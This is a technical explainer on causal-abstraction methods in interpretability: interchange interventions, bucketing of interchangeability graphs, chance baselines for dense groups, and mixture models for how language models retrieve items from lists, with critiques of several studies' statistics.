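A swap that does nothing also produces groups, one for each value of the proposed variable, because it succeeds when the base and source have the same value.

| Explanation | Success rates of single inputs | Pattern across pairs |
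|---|---|---|
| Slightly imprecise alignment | All about the same | No groups |
| Mechanism used on some inputs | High for some, low for others | One group that works, and a remainder that fails even within itself |
| Wrong but correlated variable | May be the same for all | Several groups, with failures between them |
| Swap with no effect | Higher for common values | One group for each value of the proposed variable |

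Success rates for single inputs don't always distinguish scattered failures from failures between groups of inputs. Suppose there are two groups of 500 inputs, and every swap succeeds within a group but only 40 percent succeed between groups. Each input then succeeds in about 70 percent of its swaps, just as it would if the failures were scattered, so only the results for pairs reveal the groups.

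### From pairs to buckets

An interchangeability graph records those results. Each input is a node, and an edge joins two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. Geiger and colleagues introduced this analysis in their 2020 study of BERT. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues turned it into a general procedure for diagnosing partial scores:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap isn't simply a failure at the task.
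2. Find a candidate alignment with DAS or another method. An intermediate score is the reason to continue.
3. Run the swaps between all pairs of sampled inputs, build the graph and search it for groups in which at least 98 percent of the possible edges are present. Each such group is a bucket, and the inputs left over form one more.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to, and test it on inputs that it hasn't seen.

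The share of edges present, called the density, is usually lower than the IIA because an edge requires the intervention to succeed in both directions. If the two directions failed independently, an IIA of 84 percent would give a density of about 70 percent.

Finding the largest group in a graph is computationally very hard, so the procedure uses a greedy search. The search runs once from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. At each step it adds the input that leaves the group densest, and it stops when any addition would take the density below 98 percent. The largest of the ten resulting groups becomes a bucket. The procedure then removes those inputs and repeats the search on the rest.

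The 98 percent threshold makes the search less brittle than the 2020 requirement of complete groups, under which a single failed swap could exclude an input. But a bucket of 100 or more inputs can include one that fails with every other member, since that input's missing edges make up no more than 2 percent of the total. A bucket's IIA is also at least 98 percent by construction, so reporting that figure only confirms that the search applied its threshold. The informative facts are how large the bucket is, which inputs it contains and whether its swaps were supposed to change anything.

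### A score of 0.78 from the wrong variable

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a task whose correct structure they knew. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to read six items, t₀ to t₅, and judge a logical expression about them:

o₁ = t₂ differs from t₄
o₂ = t₀ differs from t₅
o₃ = t₁ equals t₃
o₄ = o₁ and o₂
o₅ = o₄ or o₃

The correct answer is o₅, which the network gives 99.7 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately started with too coarse a hypothesis, the trivial model, whose only variable is o₅. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at the last token, as expected. It also found a direction at an earlier token (position 77, layer 7) with an IIA of about 0.78.

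A researcher can work out what that direction would score if it carried only o₃. The calculation isn't in the paper. It assumes that o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent and each true half the time, which makes o₄ true a quarter of the time. After a swap, the network combines the source's o₃ with the base's own o₄, while the trivial model predicts the source's whole answer:

network's output = o₄(base) or o₃(source)
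prediction = o₄(source) or o₃(source)

If the source's o₃ is true, both lines are true and the swap succeeds. If it is false, the swap succeeds only when base and source have the same o₄, which happens with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 10/16. The expected score is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 10/16 = 13/16 ≈ 0.81

For comparison, a swap that has no effect succeeds when the base and source have the same answer. Each answer is true with probability 5/8, so such a swap scores (5/8)² + (3/8)² = 34/64, or about 0.53. Scores for other possibilities can be calculated the same way.

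| What the swapped direction carries | Expected IIA for o₅ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 |
| o₄ | 0.63 |
| o₃ | 0.81 |
| o₅ | 1.00 |

The observed 0.78 is closest to the figure for o₃. The exact prediction depends on how often o₄ is true. If the dataset were balanced so that o₄ was true half the time, the expected score would be 0.75, so the three-point gap is not a major concern. But the score would also fit a direction that carried o₅ on about half of the pairs and did nothing on the others. To distinguish these explanations, we need to look at which pairs fail.

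If the direction carries only o₃, the inputs should split according to o₄:

- When o₄ is false in both inputs, the output and the prediction both equal the source's o₃, so every swap succeeds.
- When o₄ is true in both, the output and the prediction are both true, so every swap succeeds.
- When o₄ differs, one of the two is always true and the other equals the source's o₃, so half of the swaps succeed.

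The two inputs agree on o₄ in 10/16 of the pairs, and half of the other 6/16 succeed, which gives 10/16 + 6/16 × 1/2 = 13/16 again. An edge between the groups requires success in both directions, which happens only if o₃ is true in both inputs, so a quarter of the possible edges between groups should be present.

Li and colleagues found this split between inputs where o₄ was false and inputs where it was true. IIA was high within each bucket and low between them. When they searched for each variable separately, they located o₃ at the same token and layer. So the site scored 0.78 for the final answer because it carried o₃, not because it carried the answer on 78 percent of inputs or carried a noisy version of the answer.

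The layout of the prompt supports the same conclusion. Five solved examples precede the six items. If every item, comma, equals sign, label and line break is one token, position 77 is the comma after t₃. By then the network has processed t₁ and t₃, so it can compute o₃, but it can't compute o₁, o₂ or o₄ because t₄ and t₅ come later. No alignment at that token could score more than 7/8 for the final answer. A researcher could have ruled out o₅ there without running a swap, by first checking which items come before position 77.

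The bucket where o₄ is false gives stronger evidence. The answer there varies with o₃, so about half of the swaps should change it, and they do. When o₄ is true, the answer is always "true" and no swap should change it, so swaps in that bucket would succeed even if the direction carried no information.

Scoring the same swaps against the o₃ model would be an easy further check. If the direction carries o₃, the score should rise from 0.78 to nearly 1, because o₃ would also predict the outputs of the swaps that failed. The separate search for o₃ is slightly weaker evidence, since it could have found a different direction at the same site.

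### Repeating the diagnosis

Li and colleagues then made o₄ an explicit variable and started again. DAS found it almost perfectly at position 81, which is the equals sign by the count above, and less well at position 78, where the network reads t₄. When they bucketed the swaps at position 78, o₁ was always false in the target bucket. They concluded that the o₄ signal there can be broken down into o₁ and o₂, and when they searched for each variable separately, they found o₁ at this position. This fits the reading order, because o₂ depends on t₅, which comes later.

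There was less evidence for this second diagnosis. Because o₃ is true in half of the bases, the answer is often "true" whatever happens to o₄. By the same kind of calculation, a direction that carries only o₁ should score 0.875 for o₄, but a swap that does nothing already scores 0.81.

The groups are also less distinct. If the site carries only o₁, the inputs with o₁ false form a complete group containing half of all inputs. But the inputs with o₂ true form another complete group, which can be extended to five eighths of all inputs by adding those with o₁ and o₂ false and o₃ true. A greedy search may return any of these groups, depending on its starting points and how it breaks ties. Because a bucket is only one way to divide the successes, a researcher should check whether other starting points give a different division before inferring a missing variable from the bucket's members.

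From the two passes, the paper concludes that the network computes "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" rather than the equivalent "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)". The nearly perfect alignment for o₄ supports this, because the second formula has no such variable. However, the reported searches cover only the variables of the first formula. Running the same search for "o₁ or o₃" and "o₂ or o₃" would have compared the two formulas directly.

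### Buckets in which nothing should change

The procedure gave a more doubtful result on RAVEL, the benchmark of facts about cities and other entities. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to look for a city's language in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. A successful swap from Tokyo into "People in Paris speak" would make the model continue with "Japanese". The IIA on held-out data was only 14.3 percent, and the graph contained about 10 percent of the possible edges.

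The search found dense groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA near 98 percent. Cities with other languages remained in a group where nearly all swaps failed. The paper interprets this as a collapsed representation that preserves a few large language clusters but loses the distinctions needed for swaps between languages.

An inert swap would produce a very similar graph, because it succeeds exactly when two cities share a language. The graph would have one fully connected group of cities for each language, and its density would equal the chance that two cities share a language. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking, 15 percent were Spanish-speaking and the rest were divided among many small languages, that chance would be about 10 percent.

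The inert explanation also predicts the order in which the buckets appear. A greedy search tends to find the largest group first, and Huang and colleagues, who built RAVEL, list English and Spanish first among the most common of its 159 language values. In the new experiment, English separated from the other languages first and Spanish second. The training objective could also lead the search to a swap that does nothing, because multi-task DAS penalises any change to a city's other attributes and such a swap never incurs that penalty.

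A completely inert swap would succeed in both directions or in neither, so the IIA should equal the density. But if the figures of 14.3 and 10 percent describe the same pairs, about 8.6 percent of pairs succeeded in one direction only, so the swaps may carry some information about language. The paper doesn't report how often a swap between languages leaves the base's answer unchanged, which would show how much information they carry. Asking for more buckets would also help, because if the swaps are inert, the next most common languages should split off one by one.

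Geiger and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that if a group contains only one value of the proposed variable, no swap within it should change the output, so success there is not evidence for the variable. Their search therefore first discarded inputs that had too few successful swaps in which the output changed, then looked for a complete group. Bucketing could include the same safeguard. At a minimum, a study should report each bucket's IIA on the swaps that were supposed to change the answer, of which a bucket of English-speaking cities has none.

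### Dense groups that arise by chance

Even if failures are scattered at random, some sets of inputs will happen to have no failures among them. With n inputs and density p, the expected number of complete groups of size k is

C(n, k) × p^(k(k−1)/2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n, and the exponent is the number of edges that all have to be present. For 1,000 inputs and a density of 0.7, the formula gives about eight complete groups of 26 but only 0.03 of size 27. Mathematicians had long known that the largest complete group in a large random graph almost always has one of two neighbouring sizes. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018), in *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, proved the same for groups with some edges missing. Their approximate formula puts the largest complete group in this graph at 24 or 25.

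So a group of about 25 inputs is no evidence of a mechanism, even though all of its several hundred swaps succeed. With the 98 percent threshold, groups that arise by chance can be slightly larger. The sizes below are the largest for which the expected number of chance groups is at least one.

| Density among 1,000 inputs | Complete group | Group with 98% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 16 |
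| 0.7 | 26 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 69 | about 120 |

Groups that arise by chance make up a larger share of a small sample. With 100 inputs and a density of 0.7, the threshold allows a chance group of about 18 inputs, which a researcher could easily describe as a mechanism that works on 18 percent of inputs.

The density also matters for the BERT result of 2020. Geiger and colleagues ruled out chance by comparing their result with a random graph with a density of 0.5. That density is cautious if a swap makes the answer random, since two random answers would both be right only a quarter of the time, but it is too low if most swaps succeed for uninteresting reasons. At a density of 0.9, chance alone would produce complete groups of about 84 examples, and only the largest of their four groups, with 98 examples, would stand out. Geiger and colleagues also found that those 98 examples used only 13 of the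 dataset's 69 distinct substituted words, so the group had recognisable content.

These theoretical sizes aren't quite the right standard for a greedy search, which usually misses the largest group. *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple greedy search of a large random graph with density 0.5 finds complete groups of only about half the maximum size. It also cites an earlier result that an adapted greedy method finds groups twice as large if the threshold is lowered to 95.1 percent of the edges. *Finding Dense Subgraphs in G(n, 1/2)* (2008) shows that groups of that density can't get much larger, with a limit of 2.784 log₂ n members. The size of the group a search finds by chance therefore depends on the threshold and the algorithm as well as on the graph.

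### Comparing the groups with a shuffled graph

The simplest way to account for all of this is to run the same search on shuffled graphs. The researcher keeps the number of edges fixed, assigns the edges to random pairs of inputs, and searches with the same threshold and number of starting points. Repeating this 99 times shows how large a group the search finds when there is no pattern. The rank formula from the random-network control then gives a p-value, without any new swaps.

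Li and colleagues report no such comparison. They rely on the classifier, which offers some protection: if a group arose by chance, nothing about an input would predict whether it belongs, and the classifier would do no better on unseen inputs than always guessing the most common bucket. In the logic task, one classifier received the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃. Another received features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an internal state with a few active features out of many possible ones. Both predicted the buckets of unseen inputs, and they mostly agreed.

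The classifier's accuracy needs a baseline too. If o₄ is false in three quarters of the inputs, a classifier that always predicts that bucket is right 75 percent of the time. On the language task, the classifier reproduced the buckets with 90 percent accuracy. Its input was the model's state at the end of the city's name, which one would expect to contain information about the city's language. It could therefore have sorted cities into English, Spanish and other even if the swaps had had no effect. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the language buckets, since at a density of 0.1 it produces groups of only about six. The comparison with a shuffled graph matters most for partial scores of 70 to 95 percent, where the graph is dense and chance produces large groups.

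A plain shuffle doesn't account for the possibility that some inputs succeed more often than others for trivial reasons, such as containing a name that the network handles unusually well. A stricter shuffle keeps each input's number of edges. It repeatedly picks two edges, say a–b and c–d, and replaces them with a–d and c–b if neither exists yet. Bogerd (2020), in *Quasi-cliques in inhomogeneous random graphs*, found that the size of the largest dense group still falls within a narrow range when nodes differ in how readily they connect, so the stricter shuffle should also give a fairly stable baseline.

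Running both shuffles helps to distinguish a mechanism that works on only some inputs from a wrong variable. Suppose 837 of 1,000 inputs all swap successfully with one another and the rest swap with none. The plain shuffle breaks up that group, but the stricter shuffle can't change it, because any edge it could add already exists. Now suppose there are two groups of 500, with every edge present within them and none between them. Both shuffles reduce the largest complete group from 500 to about 15. A group that stands out only against the plain shuffle may just consist of inputs that succeed more often. A group that stands out against both belongs to a graph in which success depends on which inputs are paired. The contrast is weaker when one group is much larger than the others, because the stricter shuffle has few edges outside that group to rearrange.

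Failed swaps between two groups of inputs don't prove that the variable is wrong, however. The network might carry the right variable in a different direction for each group, so that a swap between them transfers nothing useful. The outputs of the failed swaps can help distinguish these explanations. If the direction carries a different variable, as in the logic task, a model with that variable should predict the outputs of both the failed and the successful swaps.

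## Testing whether the network mixes several mechanisms

If no single algorithm explains the pattern of failed swaps, the network may be using more than one mechanism. Researchers use "mixture" for three different situations, any of which can produce a score of 70 percent.

The network may use different mechanisms for different inputs. In the addition task, it could add X and Y first when X is small, and Y and Z first when X is large.

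The network may instead run several mechanisms at once on every input and combine their results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives addition as an example. Language models separately compute whether a sum is even and what its last digit is, and combine these partial results to reach an answer such as 36 + 59 = 95.

The network may instead have a single mechanism whose computation is only half finished at the layer under study. For example, the state after layer 7 could hold a partly formed X + Y that layer 9 completes.

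### Experiments that separate the three

To tell whether a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs or runs them in parallel, a researcher needs pairs on which every mechanism predicts a different output, and must examine the output probabilities after each swap. If the network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, nearly all the probability goes to one mechanism's answer, and the inputs determine which one. If the mechanisms run in parallel, several of their answers get substantial probability after the same swap. An average over many pairs can't distinguish the two cases, because several answers get substantial probability in the average either way.

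Another test is to disable the mechanism that normally decides the answer. If the network then gives the answer that another mechanism would produce, that other mechanism was already available on the same input.

The researcher can check for a half-finished computation by repeating the search at neighbouring layers. If the computation was only half-finished, one high-level model should fit almost perfectly a few layers later, whereas a real mixture persists until the network produces its answer. The network may also process some inputs faster than others. If some sums are ready by layer 7 and others only by layer 9, a search at layer 7 will seem to show groups of inputs handled by different mechanisms. Tracking each input across layers can distinguish this case from a real mixture. If inputs move from one group to another in the order that a single algorithm would produce, the network runs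 that algorithm faster on some inputs than on others.

### Dividing the inputs among several models

Pîslar and colleagues developed the combined causal model for cases where no single algorithm fits. It divides the inputs into shares and assigns each share to one high-level model. On any input, only the variables of the assigned model are active, and all other variables take an empty value. Their example for the addition task divides the prompts by the size of X:

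| Share | Intermediate variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X is at most 3 | P = X + Y | P + Z |
| X is 4, 5 or 6 | P = Y + Z | X + P |
| X is above 6 | P = X + Y + Z | P |

For (2, 3, 4) the combined model stores 5, and for (5, 1, 7) it stores 8. The last row is the trivial model, which is assigned every input that no other model explains.

To find the shares, they build an interchangeability graph for each model, in which a pair that succeeds in only one direction counts as half an edge. The average edge weight within a group of inputs is that group's IIA. The researcher chooses a minimum IIA, and a greedy search assigns the inputs:

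1. For each model, rank the unassigned inputs by how many successful swaps they take part in.
2. Add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stays above the minimum.
3. Give the largest group to its model and remove those inputs from the graphs.
4. Repeat with the remaining models, and leave whatever is left to the trivial model.

The paper works through a case with eight inputs, two models and a minimum IIA of 40 percent. The better model's graph has an IIA of 8/28, or 29 percent, over all eight inputs. The search ranks the inputs 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8, 6 and ends with the group 1, 7, 4, 5, 2, which has an IIA of 45 percent. The other model has no successful swaps among the remaining inputs, 3, 6 and 8, so the search assigns it no inputs. One model therefore accounts for all five covered inputs, although the paper presents the result as a combination that covers 62 percent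 of the inputs.

In this example the search skips input 3, but in the paper's main description it stops at the first input that would take the set below the minimum. This can make a large difference if, for example, there are two equal groups and swaps always work within a group and never between groups. The ranking then mixes the groups at random. With a minimum of 100 percent, a search that stops would end after about two inputs, while one that skips would find a whole group.

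The IIA of a combined model covers only swaps where the base and source belong to the same share. If the base belongs to the X + Y share and the source to the Y + Z share, the variable X + Y has no value in the source, so the combined model makes no usable prediction. With two equal shares, half of all pairs go untested.

### Strength against IIA

A combined model can always reach an IIA of 100 percent by assigning every input to the trivial model, so Pîslar and colleagues also report its strength, the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial models. Raising the minimum IIA moves more inputs to the trivial model and lowers the strength, so a curve over several minimums is more informative than a single pair of IIA and strength values. Pîslar and colleagues used minimums of 80, 90, 95 and 100 percent.

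At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models were stronger than their components when the minimum was 90 percent or higher. Combining the X + Y model with the X or Y model increased strength, as did combining the Y + Z or X + Z model with the Z model, and the combination of all the models was the strongest. At a minimum of 80 percent, the differences disappeared.

They found the same pattern at layer 10 of the network that evaluates Boolean expressions:

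| Model | Inputs covered at 100% IIA | Inputs covered at 80% IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Any single model | 50% or fewer | 100% |
| "Not" before X, plus the value of X after that "not" | 75% | 100% |
| "Not" before X, plus the De Morgan version of that value | 88% | 100% |

The paper doesn't compare these gains with what the search would find if the swaps had no effect. The task determines this baseline. In 32 of the 64 expressions, the part containing Y settles the answer whatever X is, as in "X and false". Swapping a variable that depends only on X shouldn't change the answer for these inputs, so a swap with no effect succeeds on every pair of them. These inputs also rank highest, so the greedy search finds them first.

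Of the other 32 expressions, 16 have no "not" before X. If the second model's variable is the presence of that "not", it has the same value for all 16, so an inert swap succeeds among them too. Even when swaps transfer no information, then, one model covers 50 percent of the inputs and two models cover 75 percent, all at 100 percent IIA. Only the 88 percent result exceeds this baseline, by eight inputs. The swaps weren't completely inert, since they scored above the floor of about 75 percent over all 64 inputs, but the coverage figures are weak evidence that the network uses two mechanisms. The addition task is a better test, because an inert swap can cover only 10 percent of the prompts for each nontrivial model.

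Pîslar and colleagues interpret both results as evidence that a network goes through the stages of a computation at different layers for different inputs. If so, layer 7 of the addition network contains a half-finished computation, not two rival ways of adding. They divided the inputs at only one layer per task and didn't follow individual inputs from layer to layer, so this interpretation remains untested.

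### Three ways of finding a word in a list

The best evidence for a mixture in pretrained language models comes from prompts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies with two or three such groups found that models retrieve the answer by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether this holds for lists of up to 20 groups, using nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine models on two of its ten tasks, and two of the models on all ten.

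They compared three mechanisms, which differ in what the network stores before it retrieves the answer:

- The positional mechanism stores the number of the group in question, here 4.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, "Tim", and looks up what goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", and follows it if that word is in the prompt.

Some questions require the reflexive mechanism, although it seems roundabout. A lookup from "tea" to "Tim" can't answer "Who loves tea?", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about it. The network has to use a pointer that it stored earlier.

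To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the entire state at the last token from a source prompt into a base prompt. If the prompt above is the base, the source could be "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

| What the swap carries | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | tea |
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Word in the question: Ann | ale |
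| Pointer to the answer: pie | pie |

With 20 groups, position alone determined the output when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 percent of outputs in the middle. In the middle, the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last word of its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. Many outputs matched none of the three predictions but lay close to the swapped position, as expected if the network stores middle positions only roughly. The pattern held across all nine models. Position also became less reliable in the middle as the list grew, which explains why the studies of short lists had found only the positional mechanism.

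The output "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the source's own answer, so a swap that copied a finished answer would produce it too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't occur in the base. At the layer just before retrieval, the swap no longer produced the source's answer. One layer later, the model answered "cod". The earlier layer thus held a pointer, and the later one held the finished answer. They had chosen the earlier layer because swaps there don't copy the answer, so the absence of "cod" partly follows from that choice. The informative result is that swaps at the same layer did produce the source's answer when the base contained that word.

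This experiment also provides evidence about whether the mechanisms run in parallel. When the base lacked the word that the lexical or reflexive mechanism depends on, the outputs followed the rough position instead, so position was available even where it didn't normally decide the answer. When two mechanisms pointed to the same group, the model consistently chose that group. The paper also plots average output scores with a separate peak for each mechanism, but this is weaker evidence, since averaging over prompts that each follow only one mechanism would produce the same peaks.

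### How well the combined model fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't assign each input to one mechanism. Their combined model gives the word in group i a score to which all three mechanisms contribute:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex[l] × 1[i = l] + w_ref[r] × 1[i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the three mechanisms point to after the swap, and N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ depends on p, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one group, by a weight that depends on where that group is in the list.

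With 20 groups there are 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. They ran 150 swaps for each combination and averaged the output probabilities. They fitted the model's weights on 70 percent of the combinations and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They measured the fit by Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on one task, by the answer's position within its group.

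| Model of the output | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Rough position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

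The paper's headline figure of 95 percent agreement is the average of the top row. It measures similarity between distributions, so it isn't comparable with an IIA of 95 percent.

The paper compares this figure with 0.44 for exact position alone, which exaggerates the gain from the other mechanisms. A model that puts all its probability on one group scores badly whenever the real outputs are spread out, and here it scores worse than a model that gives every group equal probability. Rough position alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together add between 0.12 and 0.26. That gain is still substantial, and it comes from the expected mechanism. Leaving out the lexical mechanism barely changes the score when the answer comes first, and leaving out the reflexive one lowers it only a little when the answer comes last.

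### The same boundary without prior knowledge

Li and colleagues repeated the test of position on Gemma-2-2B with lists of ten groups, each similar to "John fills a cup with beer". They swapped the state at layer 15 among 512 prompts that the model answers correctly. The interchangeability graph contained only 24 percent of the possible edges.

Their bucketing procedure recovered the earlier finding about the middle of the list without using it. The bucket where position works consisted mainly of prompts about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from 0), and the prompts about groups 3 to 8 were left over. Inert swaps can't explain this bucket, because about three quarters of the swaps between prompts from these four groups should change the position and therefore the answer.

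They then used classifiers to predict which unseen prompts belonged in the bucket. Prompts selected by a rule based only on the group number had an IIA of 90 percent and 81 percent of the possible edges. Those selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features from inside the network had 98 and 97 percent. A classifier can raise both figures by selecting fewer prompts, so they should be reported with the size of the selected bucket.

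The boundary is also less sharp than it looks from the list of group numbers. If the prompts are spread evenly over the ten groups, pairs among the four good groups make up 16 percent of all pairs. Since 81 percent of those edges are present, these pairs would account for about 13 of the 24 percentage points. The other 11 points, nearly half of the successful pairs, would involve a group from the middle.

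This fits the account by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which all three mechanisms operate throughout and the positional signal gradually becomes less precise towards the middle. Parallel mechanisms whose influence varies from input to input can therefore also produce a clean bucket, so finding one is not evidence that the network divides its inputs between mechanisms.

### Can a free division rescue any hypothesis?

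The main objection to combined models is that a researcher who can divide the inputs freely can make almost any hypothesis fit. With six nontrivial models and the trivial one, there are 7¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the 1,000 addition prompts, so specifying one assignment takes about 2,800 yes-or-no decisions. The Boolean baseline shows that this can happen, since two models could cover three quarters of the inputs perfectly with swaps that do nothing.

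A real division of the inputs between mechanisms should arguably be predictable. Pîslar and colleagues scored each share on the same inputs they had used to choose it. A stricter test would form the shares from half of the prompts, find a rule such as "X is at most 3", apply it to the other half and score the swaps there. Li and colleagues did this for the binding task, and their rule held up. But the groups in the Boolean baseline would also pass this test, because whether "the part with Y settles the answer" is perfectly predictable.

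A second reply is to count the parameters the researcher added. The model by Gur-Arieh and colleagues has 44 for lists of 20 groups: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three parameters for the width of the bell curve. It has to match 8,000 distributions over 20 words, so it has little room to memorise them. Its held-out test is fairly easy, though, because every position in a test combination also occurs in training.

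When a combination of models divides the inputs into separately scored groups, a fair comparison gives a single model the same number of groups. In the Boolean baseline, a single variable would cover all 64 inputs at 100 percent IIA if it had two groups, one for "true" and one for "false". In the addition network, an input for which nothing has been added yet should fit the X + Y model as well as the X model. If adding the X model still increases coverage, the reason may be that swaps between inputs at different stages fail and the X + Y model was given only one of the resulting groups. Scoring the X + Y model on two groups would test this.

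The strictest test requires each model in the mixture to do better than the others on the inputs assigned to it, using fresh pairs where the swap should change the answer. The greedy search doesn't require this. It picks the model that fits the largest group of inputs and assigns that group to it, even if another model fits the same inputs equally well.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mixture component that adds little or nothing to the fit. The paper studies how ten language models choose between "he", "she" and "they" for a person when the text also mentions someone with a different pronoun. Its mixture has three components, which are the pronoun the text gave for that person, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotypical pronoun for the person's occupation. The mixture's fit, measured as similarity,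 ranges from 0.915 to 0.995. Removing the component for the pronoun the text gave left the fit unchanged or improved it in four of the ten models, and lowered it by at most 0.024 in the others.

The largest improvement in fit was from 0.953 to 0.975. A mixture can give any component zero weight, so a fully fitted mixture can't do worse than its components on the same data. If it does score lower than one of them, either the fitting stopped too early or the mixture overfitted and did worse on other data. High similarity is also weaker evidence when there are only three possible answers. In nine of the ten models, the component that contributed so little reached at least 0.86 by itself. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that a single mechanism they didn't test might fit as well as their mixture.

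A network may be doing the same thing on two groups of inputs even when separate searches on them give different results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They searched separately in four bands of word frequency, from rare to common, and the circuits differed from band to band. However, connections found in only one band improved performance in all bands about equally, and only 1 to 2 percent of them reappeared when the search was repeated. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

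To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised list when given another. The tests detected the difference in six networks that used different components for the two rules.

A researcher can adapt this test to swaps by training an alignment for X + Y on one group of prompts and scoring it on the other. If the alignment works equally well on the second group, the prompts don't need to be divided. If it fails, a new search for X + Y on the second group can show whether the groups differ only in the directions that encode X + Y.
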